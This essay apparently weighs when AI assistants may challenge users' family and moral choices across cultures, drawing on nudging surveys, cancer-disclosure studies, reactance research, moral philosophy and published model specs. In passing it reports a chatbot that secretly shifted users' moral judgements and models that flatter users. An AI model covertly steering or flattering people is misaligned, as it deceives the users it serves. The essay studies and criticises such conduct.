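Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging*, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of eight countries in late 2016. People approved or disapproved of 15 possible government policies, including calorie labels in chain restaurants, automatic enrolment with a green energy supplier and a ban on sweets near supermarket tills. Combining the results with earlier surveys, the researchers sorted countries into three groups:

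- In Australia, Brazil, Canada, Russia, South Africa, the United States and much of Western Europe, majorities approved of most nudges that served a legitimate purpose and fitted most people's interests and values.
- In China and South Korea, large majorities approved of nearly everything.
- In Japan, Denmark and Hungary, majorities usually approved, but by smaller margins.

Japan had the lowest approval for 13 of the 15 policies. Only 47% of Japanese respondents supported making large grocery stores display their healthiest food prominently. In most countries, majorities opposed adding a carbon charge to air tickets or a charitable donation to tax returns unless people opted out, but strong majorities in China and South Korea approved of such defaults. Much of this research classes both Japan and South Korea as collectivist, yet they are at opposite ends of the survey, so collectivism is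 a poor guide to whether people approve of nudges.

Differences between countries were also small compared with differences within them. Sunstein and colleagues calculated:

*country's share = variation between countries / total variation*

This share was 2.4% for public information campaigns and between about 10% and 12% for the other kinds of policy. Of these policies, information campaigns are most like an assistant that openly gives its reasons, so countries may differ little in their views on open argument. However, almost everyone supported these campaigns, which left little room for countries to differ.

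The policy closest to covert steering would have required cinemas to flash messages against smoking and overeating on screen too briefly for viewers to notice. The researchers expected people to reject it, but majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved. This doesn't show that people there would accept hidden influence on their views about marriage or religion, because most people already regard smoking as harmful and a government was proposing the policy.

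Sunstein and colleagues suspect that approval depends partly on trust in government. *Trusting nudges* reports surveys from Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States in 2017 and 2018, in which people who trusted public institutions more also approved of nudges more. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Danes trust their government more than most people do, yet approve of nudges less. South Koreans approved of nearly all the policies during weeks of mass protests against their president. Some Chinese respondents may also have been afraid to disapprove, even though the researchers promised anonymity.

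### Who should hear a grave diagnosis

Research on medical disclosure is closer to family decisions like the one about the sister. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) reports interviews about a patient with incurable cancer. The interviewees were 800 people aged 65 or over, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County.

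| | Korean Americans | Mexican Americans | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Tell the patient they will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| Let the patient decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans thought the family should decide about life support. At least 90% of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family the truth, so the disagreement about disclosure was mainly over whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

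Attitudes also varied within groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers wanted the patient to know the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the others. But the more assimilated group was no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support (36% against 42%). So people may come to favour telling patients their diagnosis while still believing that families should decide.

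Attitudes can change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Respect for patient autonomy, which now looks like a settled American belief, became standard medical practice in less than 20 years.

The evidence of change in Japan is patchier. The studies that Blackhall and colleagues cite found that Japanese doctors rarely told patients they had cancer. In a later comparison described in *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, only 16.3% of doctors treating children with cancer in Japan left disclosure to the family, compared with 6.9% in the United States. But *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* summarises a 2011 study in which Japanese doctors disclosed the diagnosis to only 44.3% of patients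 under 60 with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. These studies cover different illnesses and patients, so they don't show a trend.

In China, cancer patients and their relatives often disagree about whether the patient should be told the diagnosis. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which 89.6% of patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50% of relatives (plausible range 33% to 67%) chose to hide it. In a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 70.5% supported telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family in practice.

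Hiding the truth often fails, too. The *Conspiracy of Silence* review summarises another study in which 60 of the 97 Chinese patients who knew about their cancer had worked it out for themselves, for example from their medical records or their relatives' behaviour.

The Chinese results show a risk in designing an assistant to respect local norms. A practice can be normal in a country even though most of the people subjected to it would prefer something else. A company that surveyed only relatives might conclude that its assistant should help to hide diagnoses from patients.

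### Choosing through relationships

Family-centred decisions can still involve personal choice. According to the theory of relational autonomy, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, people choose for themselves through their relationships. Family and friends help people work out what they want and give them the confidence to act on it, and what people want often involves their family and friends. A woman who asks her son to deal with her doctors may be making her own decision about how to handle her illness.

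Frank, Blackhall and colleagues continued the Los Angeles research among older Korean Americans in *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics*. The 1995 paper had already warned that insisting on patient autonomy when it conflicts with a patient's deepest values could be another way of saying "doctor knows best". Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to receive the information and make the decisions themselves or leave both to their family, then respecting the answer.

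Dworkin's conditions show why asking matters. Suppose a daughter wants an assistant to write a message telling her mother that her tumour is only a lump, as some relatives interviewed by Hu and colleagues had done. If the mother doesn't know about the deception and hasn't agreed to it, the daughter is being paternalistic, and an assistant that objects on the mother's behalf is not. But if the mother once said "If it's ever serious, tell my children and not me", she has consented to her family's silence, and the message would carry out her wishes.

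Relational autonomy also changes how an assistant might answer the user who wants their sister to stay near their parents. The sister may want to hear what her family thinks before deciding, and if she stays because she loves her parents, the choice is still hers. An assistant that replies "This is her decision alone" assumes that a decision is freer when relatives keep out of it. A better reply could help the user explain how they feel and suggest asking the sister what would make either choice bearable.

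A serious objection to this view is that it can hide pressure on weaker family members. Hu and colleagues' 41 interviews contain several examples. One person said their eldest uncle had the final say and absolutely opposed telling their grandmother about her cancer. The uncle who was paying most of the bills agreed, so the rest of the family went along. Another interviewee wanted to tell their mother the truth gradually, but their father wouldn't allow it. In both families, saying "we decided together" would have hidden who had power and who had no say.

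Accepting relational autonomy doesn't require endorsing such cases, because relationships can weaken a person's ability to choose as well as support it. Useful tests are whether the person knows what others are deciding for her, whether she could refuse without losing money, housing or contact with her family, and whether she could change her mind later. Even if she meets all three conditions, her agreement isn't conclusive, because a person who has had few options may have learned to want little. These conditions are also hard for an assistant to check, because it usually hears from only one relative, who may be the one applying the pressure.

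### My freedom and our freedom

Studies of reactance, people's resistance to threats to their freedom, suggest that its strength depends on whose freedom is at stake. In *Culture, self and the emergence of reactance* (Jonas, Graupmann and colleagues, 2009), 105 students in Britain imagined either a colleague asking to borrow their personal company car for a week or another branch asking to borrow the cars that all the staff shared. Students from East Asia showed less reactance than Western Europeans to the request for their own car, a medium-sized difference of 0.61 standard deviations, but the two groups didn't differ significantly when the request was for the shared cars.

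An experiment with 91 students in Los Angeles found a similar pattern. Asian and Latin American students reacted less strongly than European Americans when a classmate asked to borrow their parking pass, but they reacted more strongly, and were less willing to help, when a tennis tournament wanted to take over a car park that everyone at the university used.

Differences between the groups were smaller in a larger study. Jonas and colleagues asked 320 students in Chicago to imagine a ban on toothpaste containing fluoride. On a ten-point scale of reactance, European Americans averaged 6.27 and Asian Americans 5.71. Students' views of themselves as independent or interdependent predicted their reactions slightly better than ethnic background did, but accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

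All of these participants were students, mostly in Western countries, responding to imaginary situations. The request to lend a car to a colleague may also have seemed more like a chance to help a friend than a threat to freedom, although that explanation wouldn't apply to the toothpaste.

In an experiment reported in *Cultural Differences in Psychological Reactance* (Ng, Kermani and Lalonde, 2021), 294 students in Canada read an argument for censoring social media. Some believed a first-year student had written it, and others believed it came from the Canadian government. Among those who believed it came from the government, Iranian Canadians averaged 4.95 on a seven-point scale of reactance, compared with 4.52 for European Canadians and 4.45 for East Asian Canadians. The groups didn't differ significantly when they believed a student had written it.

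The Iranian Canadians reacted more strongly, although Iran scores as far more collectivist than Canada and a simple theory of individualism would predict the opposite. Their experience of censorship helped to explain the difference, but how independent they considered themselves did not. The scale also covered whether people have a right to information, so it probably measured opinions about censorship as well as reactance.

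Ng and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that are more relevant to assistants. In one, Americans were less favourable to recycling after reading a message with words like "must" and "should" than after one with words like "could", but South Koreans showed no such difference. In the other, Taiwanese participants showed reactance when outsiders restricted their choices, but not when members of their own group did.

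Reactance matters only modestly for persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which combines many studies, reports that people who felt angrier at a message tended to be less persuaded by it, with a correlation of −0.23. Anger would therefore account for about 5% of the variation in how persuaded people were.

*Psychological reactance to system-level policies* (2025) proposes that people's resistance to measures such as car bans fades once the measures are in place. Users might similarly get used to an assistant that never helps with certain things. The assistant's objections to their personal values would be harder to get used to, because each one may concern something different.

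### From governments and doctors to software

If these patterns carried over to AI assistants, the willingness of users in collectivist societies to accept pushback would depend on what the assistant challenged. They might mind less than users elsewhere when it questions a personal plan, such as how to spend a bonus. But an assistant that challenges a duty the whole family shares could seem to threaten the family's freedom to live by its own values. Arguments against filial duty might therefore provoke the strongest resistance where a simple theory of collectivism predicts the most acceptance.

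The wording of a challenge might matter less in South Korea than in the United States, and its source might matter more in Taiwan. Japanese users might be warier than Chinese or South Korean users of an assistant that steers them for their own good. In China, some users might want an assistant to help them protect a sick parent by hiding the truth, while most sick parents would want it to object. Nobody has tested any of these predictions with assistants.

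The comparison between AI assistants and doctors or governments is most doubtful when it comes to trust. Doctors have a professional duty to put patients first and can lose their licences if they don't. Voters can remove some governments. A company earns money from its assistant, may be based abroad, and can change how the assistant behaves without users noticing. The people who told the Collective Intelligence Project that they trusted chatbots more than the companies behind them may not have considered these differences when an assistant advised them.

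Trust in one institution could reduce trust in another. Someone who trusts the Chinese government has no obvious reason to welcome moral advice from an American company, and may have reason to suspect it. People who distrust their own government might prefer a foreign assistant because local officials don't control it. In the Canadian experiment, Iranian Canadians reacted strongly to the government's argument but not to a student's, which suggests that people could accept an objection from one source and take offense at the same objection from another.

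## Whether being accepted makes pushback legitimate

Acceptance can depend on who is objecting, so acceptance alone probably doesn't entitle an assistant to push back. The Hong Kong experiment is a clearer counterexample, because participants didn't mind the chatbot that secretly shifted their moral judgements, but that didn't entitle anyone to manipulate them. Rejection doesn't show that pushback was illegitimate either. A father who closes the chat when an assistant warns that his plan could hurt his children may still have needed the warning.

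Acceptance could matter in more limited ways. Philosophers have several accounts of what entitles one party to challenge another, and the role of acceptance differs greatly among them.

### Values that hold only within a society

One argument for leaving other people's values alone comes from moral relativism:

1. Acts are never simply right or wrong, only right or wrong for a particular society.
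2. An assistant made in one society is an outsider in every other.
3. Therefore, it is wrong for the assistant to challenge the values of people in other societies, unless those societies accept such challenges.

In *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 book on morality, the philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of relativism possibly "the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". His main objection is that it starts by denying that anything is wrong independently of a society, then concludes that interfering with other societies is wrong in just that sense. If right and wrong always belong to a particular society, so does any rule against interfering. A relativist can conclude at most that silence is right for the company's own society, and even that may be false. If Americans admire people who speak up for someone under pressure, then by American standards an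 American assistant should speak up in Lagos too.

Some relativists add that a society needs its values to survive. Williams replies that this is trivially true if the society is defined by its values, and usually false if "society" means the people in it. He mentions Welsh nationalists who can give the impression that forgetting the Welsh language would kill the Welsh people. Similarly, if Indian families stopped expecting daughters to live near their parents, a way of life would end but the families would still exist. Williams accepts, however, that people who lose values central to their society may survive in a hopeless condition. A company should take that risk seriously, as one consideration among others.

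Outsiders may also have a duty to act in places where they have no right to be. Williams imagines a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody, and asks whether the burglar must stay out of it because he is trespassing. Someone could believe that American companies have no right to give moral advice in Pakistan and still want those companies' assistants to object when a user there plans to hurt his wife.

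More careful relativists avoid the inconsistency. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) separates the view that there is no single true morality from the view that people shouldn't judge or interfere with other moralities. Someone can hold the first view and reject the second. Wong's earlier work connected relativism to tolerance by adding the principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of a society that restricts its press for the good of the community. If neither facts nor logic requires that society to value free speech, outsiders who accept the principle have a reason not to interfere.

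This version is consistent, but it concerns interference, which open argument usually isn't. The principle matters more for hidden steering and for refusals that leave someone without help. It also doesn't come from relativism. Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist, and a society that rejects the principle would have no reason to follow it.

In later books, Wong argues that any adequate morality must value accommodation, because serious disagreement is inevitable and one purpose of morality is to help people cooperate. Accommodation means learning from people one disagrees with, compromising with them and preserving the relationship. An assistant could push back and still be accommodating if it took the user's sense of duty seriously. A company that never changed its rules in response to users abroad would not meet Wong's standard.

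Williams himself defended a "relativism of distance". He thought it inappropriate to call an outlook, such as a medieval samurai's, just or unjust if we could never really adopt it. Users of the same assistant seldom have outlooks that far apart. Few Nigerians think divorce is justifiable, but a Nigerian woman who asks how to leave her husband is considering a real option.

### Consent by continued use

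A company might try to avoid these disputes by pointing out that nobody has to use its assistant:

1. Users who dislike pushback can change the settings or leave.
2. People who stay when they could leave consent to how the assistant treats them.
3. People can't complain of being wronged by treatment they consented to.
4. Therefore, pushback is legitimate towards everyone who keeps using the assistant.

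The argument is strongest when consent is explicit. A user who writes "Tell me if I'm being selfish" has asked for pushback and can hardly call it paternalistic. Continued use is much weaker evidence of consent, partly because users can't consent to pushback they don't notice and many never look at the settings. Suppose 5% of users turn pushback off, but only 10% know the setting exists. Half of those who know about it have rejected pushback, and the other 90% of users haven't made a decision, so the company can't conclude that 95% accept it.

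Leaving can be difficult too. In 1748, David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. By that reasoning, he wrote, a man who wakes up on a ship at sea consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he would drown if he left. Giving up an assistant is rarely so drastic, but it may be hard for a blind user who depends on one or an employee whose job requires one. Switching to a competitor may not help much, since most of the 25 models *The Economist* tested leaned towards the same values.

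Even if the user chooses to switch pushback off, the sister hasn't agreed to be pressured, and better settings can't solve that remaining problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel warns that people have preferences about how others should behave, and that counting these automatically could restrict other people's freedom. The manager who wanted to avoid hiring women would presumably switch off objections to discrimination. So a user's informed consent can justify pushback for the user's own good, but whether the user consents doesn't determine what an assistant may do to other people.

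### Reasons that different people could accept

Some philosophers ask what people could accept instead of what they do accept. John Rawls started from what he called reasonable pluralism: people who think carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and morality. He argued that citizens should therefore settle fundamental political questions by public reason, which means giving one another reasons that don't depend on any single religion or philosophy. Gabriel applies Rawls's ideas to AI. Adapted to pushback, the argument is:

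1. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live.
2. A powerful technology that imposes one contested moral view on everyone dominates those who reasonably reject it.
3. An assistant can avoid this by relying on reasons that people with different moral outlooks could accept.
4. Therefore, pushback that rests on such reasons is legitimate.

"Grown children owe their parents nothing" fails this test. "If you exaggerate your mother's illness, your sister may stop trusting you" probably passes, because people who put family duty first and people who put personal choice first could both see why it matters. For the father whose son has come out, "He may be afraid of losing you" is more likely to pass than a claim about whether homosexuality is wrong.

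Gabriel suggests that human rights might give people everywhere shared reasons. People can support these rights on different grounds, and he cites work that finds such grounds in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He thinks each society's own principles of justice can guide AI only up to a point, because an oppressive practice may have wide local support, decent societies can still conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide by country. On this view, a practice can be challenged even where it is locally accepted.

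Critics can object that the shared reasons will be too few to be useful, or that they are already liberal. These objections are connected. If *Rᵢ* is the set of reasons that people with outlook *i* could accept, then:

*public reasons = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ*

The symbol ∩ means keeping only the reasons that all the sets share, so adding another outlook can shrink the result but never enlarge it. If one outlook includes the belief that a daughter must obey her father, then "She's an adult and may choose for herself" is no longer a public reason. Excluding that belief as unreasonable makes it a public reason again, but this assumes the equality in dispute. Political liberals start from the idea that people are free and equal, so they have already partly excluded that belief.

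Gabriel recognises that people may agree on few values. Rights against violence have broad support but give little guidance about most decisions, and support falls for rights that give more guidance, such as those to goods and services. He describes a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found they converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these words meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a global consensus may be premature.

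Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to meet fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness whatever people prefer, without waiting for a consensus. Beyond those standards, they leave room for different values. This is more useful than a nearly empty set of shared reasons, but they have to defend the standards against the charge that these reflect one culture. Lawfulness is a difficult standard because some countries punish gay relationships. An assistant that always put the law first might be unable to help a father there protect his gay son as well as it helped a father elsewhere.

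It is also unclear why assistants must follow public reason at all. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes, Rawls meant it for citizens who together "exercise final political and coercive power over one another". Grandparents and priests argue from contested beliefs every day without wronging anyone. The best reply to this objection is the earlier point about scale. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies setting norms for huge numbers of people, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. Even so, an open argument isn't equivalent to a law, however many people hear it. Public reason therefore seems better suited to limiting refusals and one-sided steering than to limiting everything an assistant may say.

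An assistant doesn't have to pretend to agree with a user when they have no shared reasons left to argue from. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), philosophers who take pluralism seriously want conflicts of value to stay visible, and an assistant that simply echoes the user hides them. The assistant could instead explain why other families would encourage the sister to go, without saying that those families are right.

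Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the user or the sister would probably want the assistant to mention the sister's side, but might be less keen for it to decide the matter.

### Authority that doesn't depend on acceptance

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a theory in which legitimate authority is a service to the people who follow it. It could support the following argument:

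1. An authority is legitimate over people if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would.
2. On some subjects, an assistant's judgement is better than that of most users.
3. Therefore, the assistant has legitimate authority over those users on those subjects, whether or not they accept it.

This is plausible for questions such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. The user already wants to stay well, and following good advice serves that aim. But Raz adds that the subject must be one where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Many people would say that deciding for oneself matters more when choosing whom to marry or how to care for one's parents. Being right about medicines therefore wouldn't give an assistant authority over the sister's job. Even on a suitable subject, the assistant knows only the reasons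 the user has typed.

People also need to be able to tell whether an authority meets these conditions, and Placani (2021) doubts that they can. The doubt is especially strong for moral advice, because a user can learn from a tax bill that tax advice was wrong but has no comparable way to learn that a sister who stayed should have gone. Some participants in the American experiments described a flattering model as objective.

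An assistant usually doesn't claim this kind of authority when it pushes back. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's view that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others", because it is meant to replace them. An assistant that says "Your sister may resent you" is giving the user just another reason, which they can weigh against their parents' needs. It would need authority in Raz's sense only if it expected obedience, or if a user asked it what to do and simply obeyed.

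Other critics of Raz think that good judgement is never enough for authority, which also requires a special bond such as consent or membership of the same community. A company in California has little such bond with a user in Lagos. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that showing a decision was justified doesn't show that the right people made it in the right way. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he adds that people can't govern themselves collectively if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so. Even if Claude's views on divorce were correct, a small group of employees would still have had an unusual influence over what millions of people hear about it.

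*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) examines this problem in Anthropic's approach and proposes a public constitution for AI instead of a private one. That would answer part of Lazar's concern within one country, but a constitution written by Americans would still be foreign to Nigerians, even if it was written democratically.

### Standing to reproach

Someone can be right that a person is behaving badly and still be the wrong one to say so. Philosophers call this a lack of standing, and it suggests an argument against pushback:

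1. A person may reproach someone only if they have the standing to do so.
2. Strangers usually lack standing to reproach people about family matters.
3. A foreign company's assistant is a stranger to the user's family.
4. Therefore, it may not reproach the user about the sister, even if the user is in the wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame describes three situations in which, according to the philosopher Linda Radzik, only certain people may criticise a wrong: when people wrong themselves, when the wrong occurs within a close relationship, and when an outsider's criticism would get in the way of the victim's own response. The cryptocurrency borrower might fit the first situation, and the user with the sister might fit the second. If the sister wants to confront the user herself, the third applies too. But Radzik also observes that people hesitate less to intervene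 once a wrong is severe enough, so an outsider could still criticise a user who planned to lock the sister in her room, even though it is a family matter.

In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Patrick Todd distinguishes the reply "Mind your own business" from "Who are you to blame me?" He imagines a man who keeps interrupting his partner. A friend might have no right to mention it but could still be privately indignant. Another friend, who also interrupts his own partner, isn't even entitled to the indignation, because he isn't committed to the value he is invoking.

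Being foreign supports at most the first reply, because the second depends on the critic's conduct. A company that designed its assistant to make lonely people feel guilty about logging off would be in a poor position to criticize anyone for emotional pressure. Critics can also be undermined by their own involvement in what they criticize. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's examples include "you gave me the means to do it", which a user could fairly say to an assistant that wrote a manipulative letter and then scolded them for sending it.

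An assistant may not be able to reproach anyone in the full sense. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can't really apologise, because they aren't the kind of agent that can have the moral relations an apology requires. Reproach plausibly requires the same kind of relation, since it calls on someone to answer for what they did. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent lets its makers avoid responsibility. If these arguments are right, an assistant's "You should be ashamed" is best understood as a remark by the company that made it.

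The company does have standing to decide its own conduct. A printer can decline to print a cruel leaflet without claiming any right to judge the customer's marriage, and an assistant can say "I won't write that your mother is dying when she isn't". The company needs less standing to refuse a request than to reproach the user, although the user loses more from a refusal.

Some philosophers think that everyone has standing to criticise, including hypocrites and meddlers. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues instead that challenges to a critic's standing matter because discussing them can improve people's understanding of the supposed wrong. A user who replies "This is none of your business" might mean that the sister asked her family to talk her out of leaving, so the assistant has good reason to ask what it has missed.

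The argument from standing is therefore stronger against sermons than against pushback in general, because a question like "What does she want?" doesn't blame anyone. Reversing the countries helps test whether foreignness matters. If a Nigerian company's assistant told an American that they were neglecting their elderly parents, some people who dislike American advice in Nigeria might find the remark refreshing. To be consistent, they would have to object to both or explain how the cases differ.

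### Majorities and the people they burden

Acceptance by a society usually means acceptance by most of the people someone asked. This leads to an argument against relying on it:

1. Some widely held values impose most of their costs on a particular group, such as daughters or gay people.
2. Those who don't bear the costs can't accept them on behalf of those who do.
3. Therefore, majority opinion can't by itself settle whether an assistant may challenge such values.

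Suppose a family rule burdens 20 people out of 100. Only 30% of those 20 want assistants to keep quiet about the rule, compared with 90% of the other 80. In a survey, 78 of the 100 would favor silence, even though most of the people burdened by the rule would not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes training AI on average preferences because it erases legitimate differences between individuals and groups. The Chinese research on cancer disclosure found this kind of split between patients and their relatives.

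Deciding whose majority should count is also hard. A woman in Lagos might belong to a church that forbids divorce and work in a profession where it is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on relativism points out that choosing the relevant group is itself a moral question. It adds that weaker members of a society may find it prudent to agree to rules that favour the powerful, but their agreement doesn't obviously give those rules moral authority over them.

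Even the sincere agreement of the people who bear the burden may not settle the question. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person who has had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone raised in better circumstances. Philosophers call wants shaped by limited options adaptive preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has used the idea to argue that governments should look at what people are actually able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. If the sister says she never wanted to work abroad, she may love her life at home, or she may have stopped wanting something she thought she could never have.

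Serene Khader, another philosopher of adaptive preferences, identifies them by their conflict with a person's basic flourishing. She doesn't assume that people who have them can't think for themselves. A woman may know exactly what she is giving up and accept it in exchange for something she needs more. For example, the sister might turn down the job because her parents look after her children. Telling her to value her career more would be useless, but help finding childcare abroad could change her decision.

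Critics see the idea of adaptive preferences as cultural imperialism. If outsiders treat local agreement as proof that they are right and local disagreement as a symptom of oppression, nothing local people say can show that the outsiders are wrong. This is a serious objection to any assistant that dismisses what users say they want. It would be especially arrogant for an assistant to conclude from a few messages that a user's preference is adaptive.

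The idea is easier to defend if outsiders also apply it to themselves. An American who regards a lonely old age as normal may have adapted too. The idea also needs evidence besides the disputed preference, such as whether people choose differently once they have more options, or what dissenters within the society say. Nussbaum argues that some human needs and virtues are universal but allows that communities can reasonably interpret them differently. Relativists doubt that much remains universal once interpretations can vary.

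Leaving local values alone can also be a colonial policy. Williams notes that relativism was popular with some British administrators in West Africa, and that modern African nationalists might well deplore its conservative implications. An American company does not help a Nigerian feminist who criticises her own society if it treats her opponents' views as Nigeria's real values.

Adaptive preferences usually justify an assistant in doing no more than offering information and asking questions. Asking "If money and childcare weren't a problem, would you still want to stay?" could help someone notice an option while leaving her free to answer yes.

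### What acceptance is evidence of

*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not as the final standard. Users' acceptance of pushback should be treated the same way. It is good evidence about whether the pushback is respectful, because what counts as an insult depends partly on local convention. If most Japanese users feel belittled when an assistant tells them what to do, the company has a reason to change the wording even if the advice is sound. Their reaction is weaker evidence about whether the advice is right.

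Reactions can also show whether people understood an objection. If a user can restate the sister's side accurately and still disagrees, they have considered it. But a user who thinks the assistant accused them of hating their parents has misunderstood its argument, and so hasn't yet rejected it. Companies should therefore ask people what they think the assistant meant, as well as whether they liked what it said.

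Acceptance matters most when the case for pushback depends on its effects. Suppose an assistant tells 100 users "It's her life", and 10 reconsider while 30 become angry and put more pressure on their sisters. If the assistant spoke up for the sisters' sake, it made things worse for more sisters than it helped. Effects matter less when the assistant declines to take part in a serious wrong, such as forging a sister's resignation letter. It would still have reason to refuse even if every user resented the refusal and found someone else to write the letter.

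## Whether one worldwide policy can be defended

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one set of rules for how their models should behave, whichever country the user is in. In that sense, both already have a worldwide policy on pushback. But the rules leave a lot to the model's judgement, and a company could keep some parts of its policy the same everywhere and vary others.

### What the companies' rules require

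In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Anthropic's model, Claude, to treat users as intelligent adults who can work out what is good for them. Claude may voice concerns about a request, but it should respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should then try to fix the bug that way. They regard moralising and paternalism as disrespectful and flattery as corrosive.

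Claude should also consider the interests of people it isn't working for. When it negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This suggests that Claude may mention the sister's wishes to the user who wants her to stay near their parents, but shouldn't become her advocate.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, which they think make most sense where mistakes would be very serious. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a particular problem for a worldwide policy, because Claude's constitution leaves open how the model's values should vary between languages, and Anthropic doesn't yet know how reliably it could steer those values.

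OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. It dropped most of its detailed style rules so that the model can adapt to what people prefer. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would like to hear. That seems to rule out giving Nigerians more traditional advice just because they are likely to prefer it.

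*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rulebook.

The new text also addresses paternalism, warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. The email is fairly easy because the user is the one likely to regret it. A letter persuading the sister to stay is harder, because she might regret staying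 even if the user is happy with the result.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company defers to users. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of authority, "even when some people might disagree with the result", because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Both companies therefore want roughly the same thing when a model disagrees with a user's lawful plan for their own life. The model should raise its concern and then let the user decide. Neither approach settles how strongly the model should raise the concern in Japanese, or whose decision the sister's job is.

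### Four designs

A company could give identical replies everywhere, changing only the language. A woman who asks how to leave a violent husband would then get the same help wherever she lives. Testing would also be simple, because any difference in meaning between two translations would be a mistake. But the same advice can have very different consequences, and telling her to call the police would be dangerous where officers will take her home to her husband instead of protecting her.

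Under a second design, the company would use the same principles in every country but vary the wording, examples and practical facts. The assistant might have to mention the sister's wishes in every language, but could do so with a tentative question in one and a plain statement in another. This fits the evidence that people in different societies hear the same words differently, and it doesn't leave anyone less protected. But changing the wording can also change the substance, for example if the assistant softens its objection in Hindi so much that users take it as praise. A company could check by asking readers in each language what the assistant's concern was. If 90% of Russian readers could identify it but only 50% of Hindi readers could, the two versions would differ in substance as well as tone.

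The third design varies the substance by country or language. Its supporters can appeal to self-government, since a company in California has little authority to decide what children in Lagos owe their parents. They can also argue that a daughter's departure matters more where the state provides no pension or home care, although shared principles applied to local facts could account for that too. But to learn a country's values, the company has to rely on a survey, a government or a group of experts, and any of these may leave out the people harmed by a local custom.

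Finally, users could choose their own settings within fixed limits. Two sisters in the same house could then choose differently, and the company wouldn't have to guess what either wants. But a user can't consent for anyone else, so the limits have to protect other people. The company still has to decide what those limits are and whether to make them the same in every country.

Here is how each design might handle the sister's job and the manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued.

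| Design | Persuading the sister to stay | Avoiding hiring women |
|---|---|---|
| Identical replies | Helps with the letter and asks what she wants, in the same words everywhere | Declines everywhere for the same reasons, and may warn about laws that don't apply |
| Shared principles, local wording | Gives the same help and raises the same question, but more or less directly | Declines everywhere, but refers to local law and local examples |
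| Different substance by country | Writes the letter without comment in some countries and argues for her freedom in others | May help where most people think men make better executives and the law allows it |
| User settings within limits | Asks what she wants unless the user has turned such questions off, but never invents an illness | Leaves out the criticism if he has turned it off, but still declines |

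The manager's case counts heavily against varying the substance, because he might get help under that design but not under the other three. On average, the people OpenAI surveyed in 19 countries opposed giving such help. Someone who favours country-based rules could make an exception for discrimination, but would then need a worldwide limit.

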